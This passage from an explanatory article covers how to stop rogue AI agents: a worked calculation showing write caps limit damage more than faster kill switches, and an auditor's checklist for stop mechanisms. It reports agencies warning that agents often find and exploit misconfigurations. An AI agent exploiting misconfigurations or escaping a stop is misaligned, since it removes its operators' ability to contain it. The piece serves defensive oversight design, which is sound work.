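In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues that security teams struggle less with stopping an agent than with identifying in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Daniel Popovski, a policy adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, goes further and calls for a shift from "big red button" thinking to rules that limit agents and prevent bad actions.

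A cap on writes can reduce the average number of unwanted writes more than a faster stop can. Suppose the shop's agents make 100 writes per second. The stop takes 15 seconds in 99% of incidents and fails in the other 1%, leaving the agents running for eight hours before anyone notices. A working stop lets through 1,500 writes and a failed one 2.88 million. The average is about 30,300 writes per incident, and failed stops account for 95% of it. Making the working stops instantaneous would reduce the average by only about 1,500 writes. If the database instead refused more than 10,000 writes in any incident, the average would fall to about 1,600.

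Like a lease, a cap works even if the monitor never runs, because the database enforces it on every write. A credential that can't be used to send more than $20 also works without the monitor, as does a network rule that lets an agent reach only the payment provider.

But permissions can't be narrow enough to prevent every harm. An agent that can send refunds can send wrong ones, and a cap low enough to make its mistakes harmless might also stop it from doing its job on a busy day. Restrictions can also fail. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies therefore ask for both narrow permissions and ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly.

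The shop should set its caps and permissions first, since they limit the damage even when everything else fails. It still needs the stop, because with only a cap, the agents can keep sending bad refunds until they reach the limit and start again when it resets.

### Checklist for an auditor

Each answer should come with a document, a log or a test that the auditor can inspect.

| Question | Acceptable answer |
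|---|---|
| What must stop, and by when? | A list of forbidden effects and a limit in seconds, with the event that starts the clock |
| What do the monitor and the stop wait for? | A list that matches a trace of the running system and names the other users of each item |
| What decides who goes next? | A specific rule for each shared resource, such as first come, first served |
| How long can the monitor wait? | A calculated maximum, with enforced limits on the agents' requests |
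| Does any step need an agent's cooperation? | No, or only a gentle first step with a forced stop behind it |
| What happens if the monitor goes silent? | The agents lose permission within a stated time, or a tested fallback takes over |
| Where does the stop act? | At the commit point of every outside action, with no way round it |
| What happens to delegated and queued work? | Each receiving system refuses it or accounts for it, and missing evidence counts as "not confirmed" |
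| What does the proof assume? | A list of assumptions, a test of each one where possible, and an explanation of why no component can escape its duty by making one false |
| How was the stop tested? | The number of trials, the longest time and every failure, separately for each load and fault |
| Who looked for late effects, and where? | Someone independent of the agents' operators, in the receiving systems' own records |
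| How much damage is possible if the stop fails? | A maximum that a system outside the agents' control enforces |
| When will the test be repeated? | After any change to models, tools, permissions or delegation, and before agents restart after an incident |
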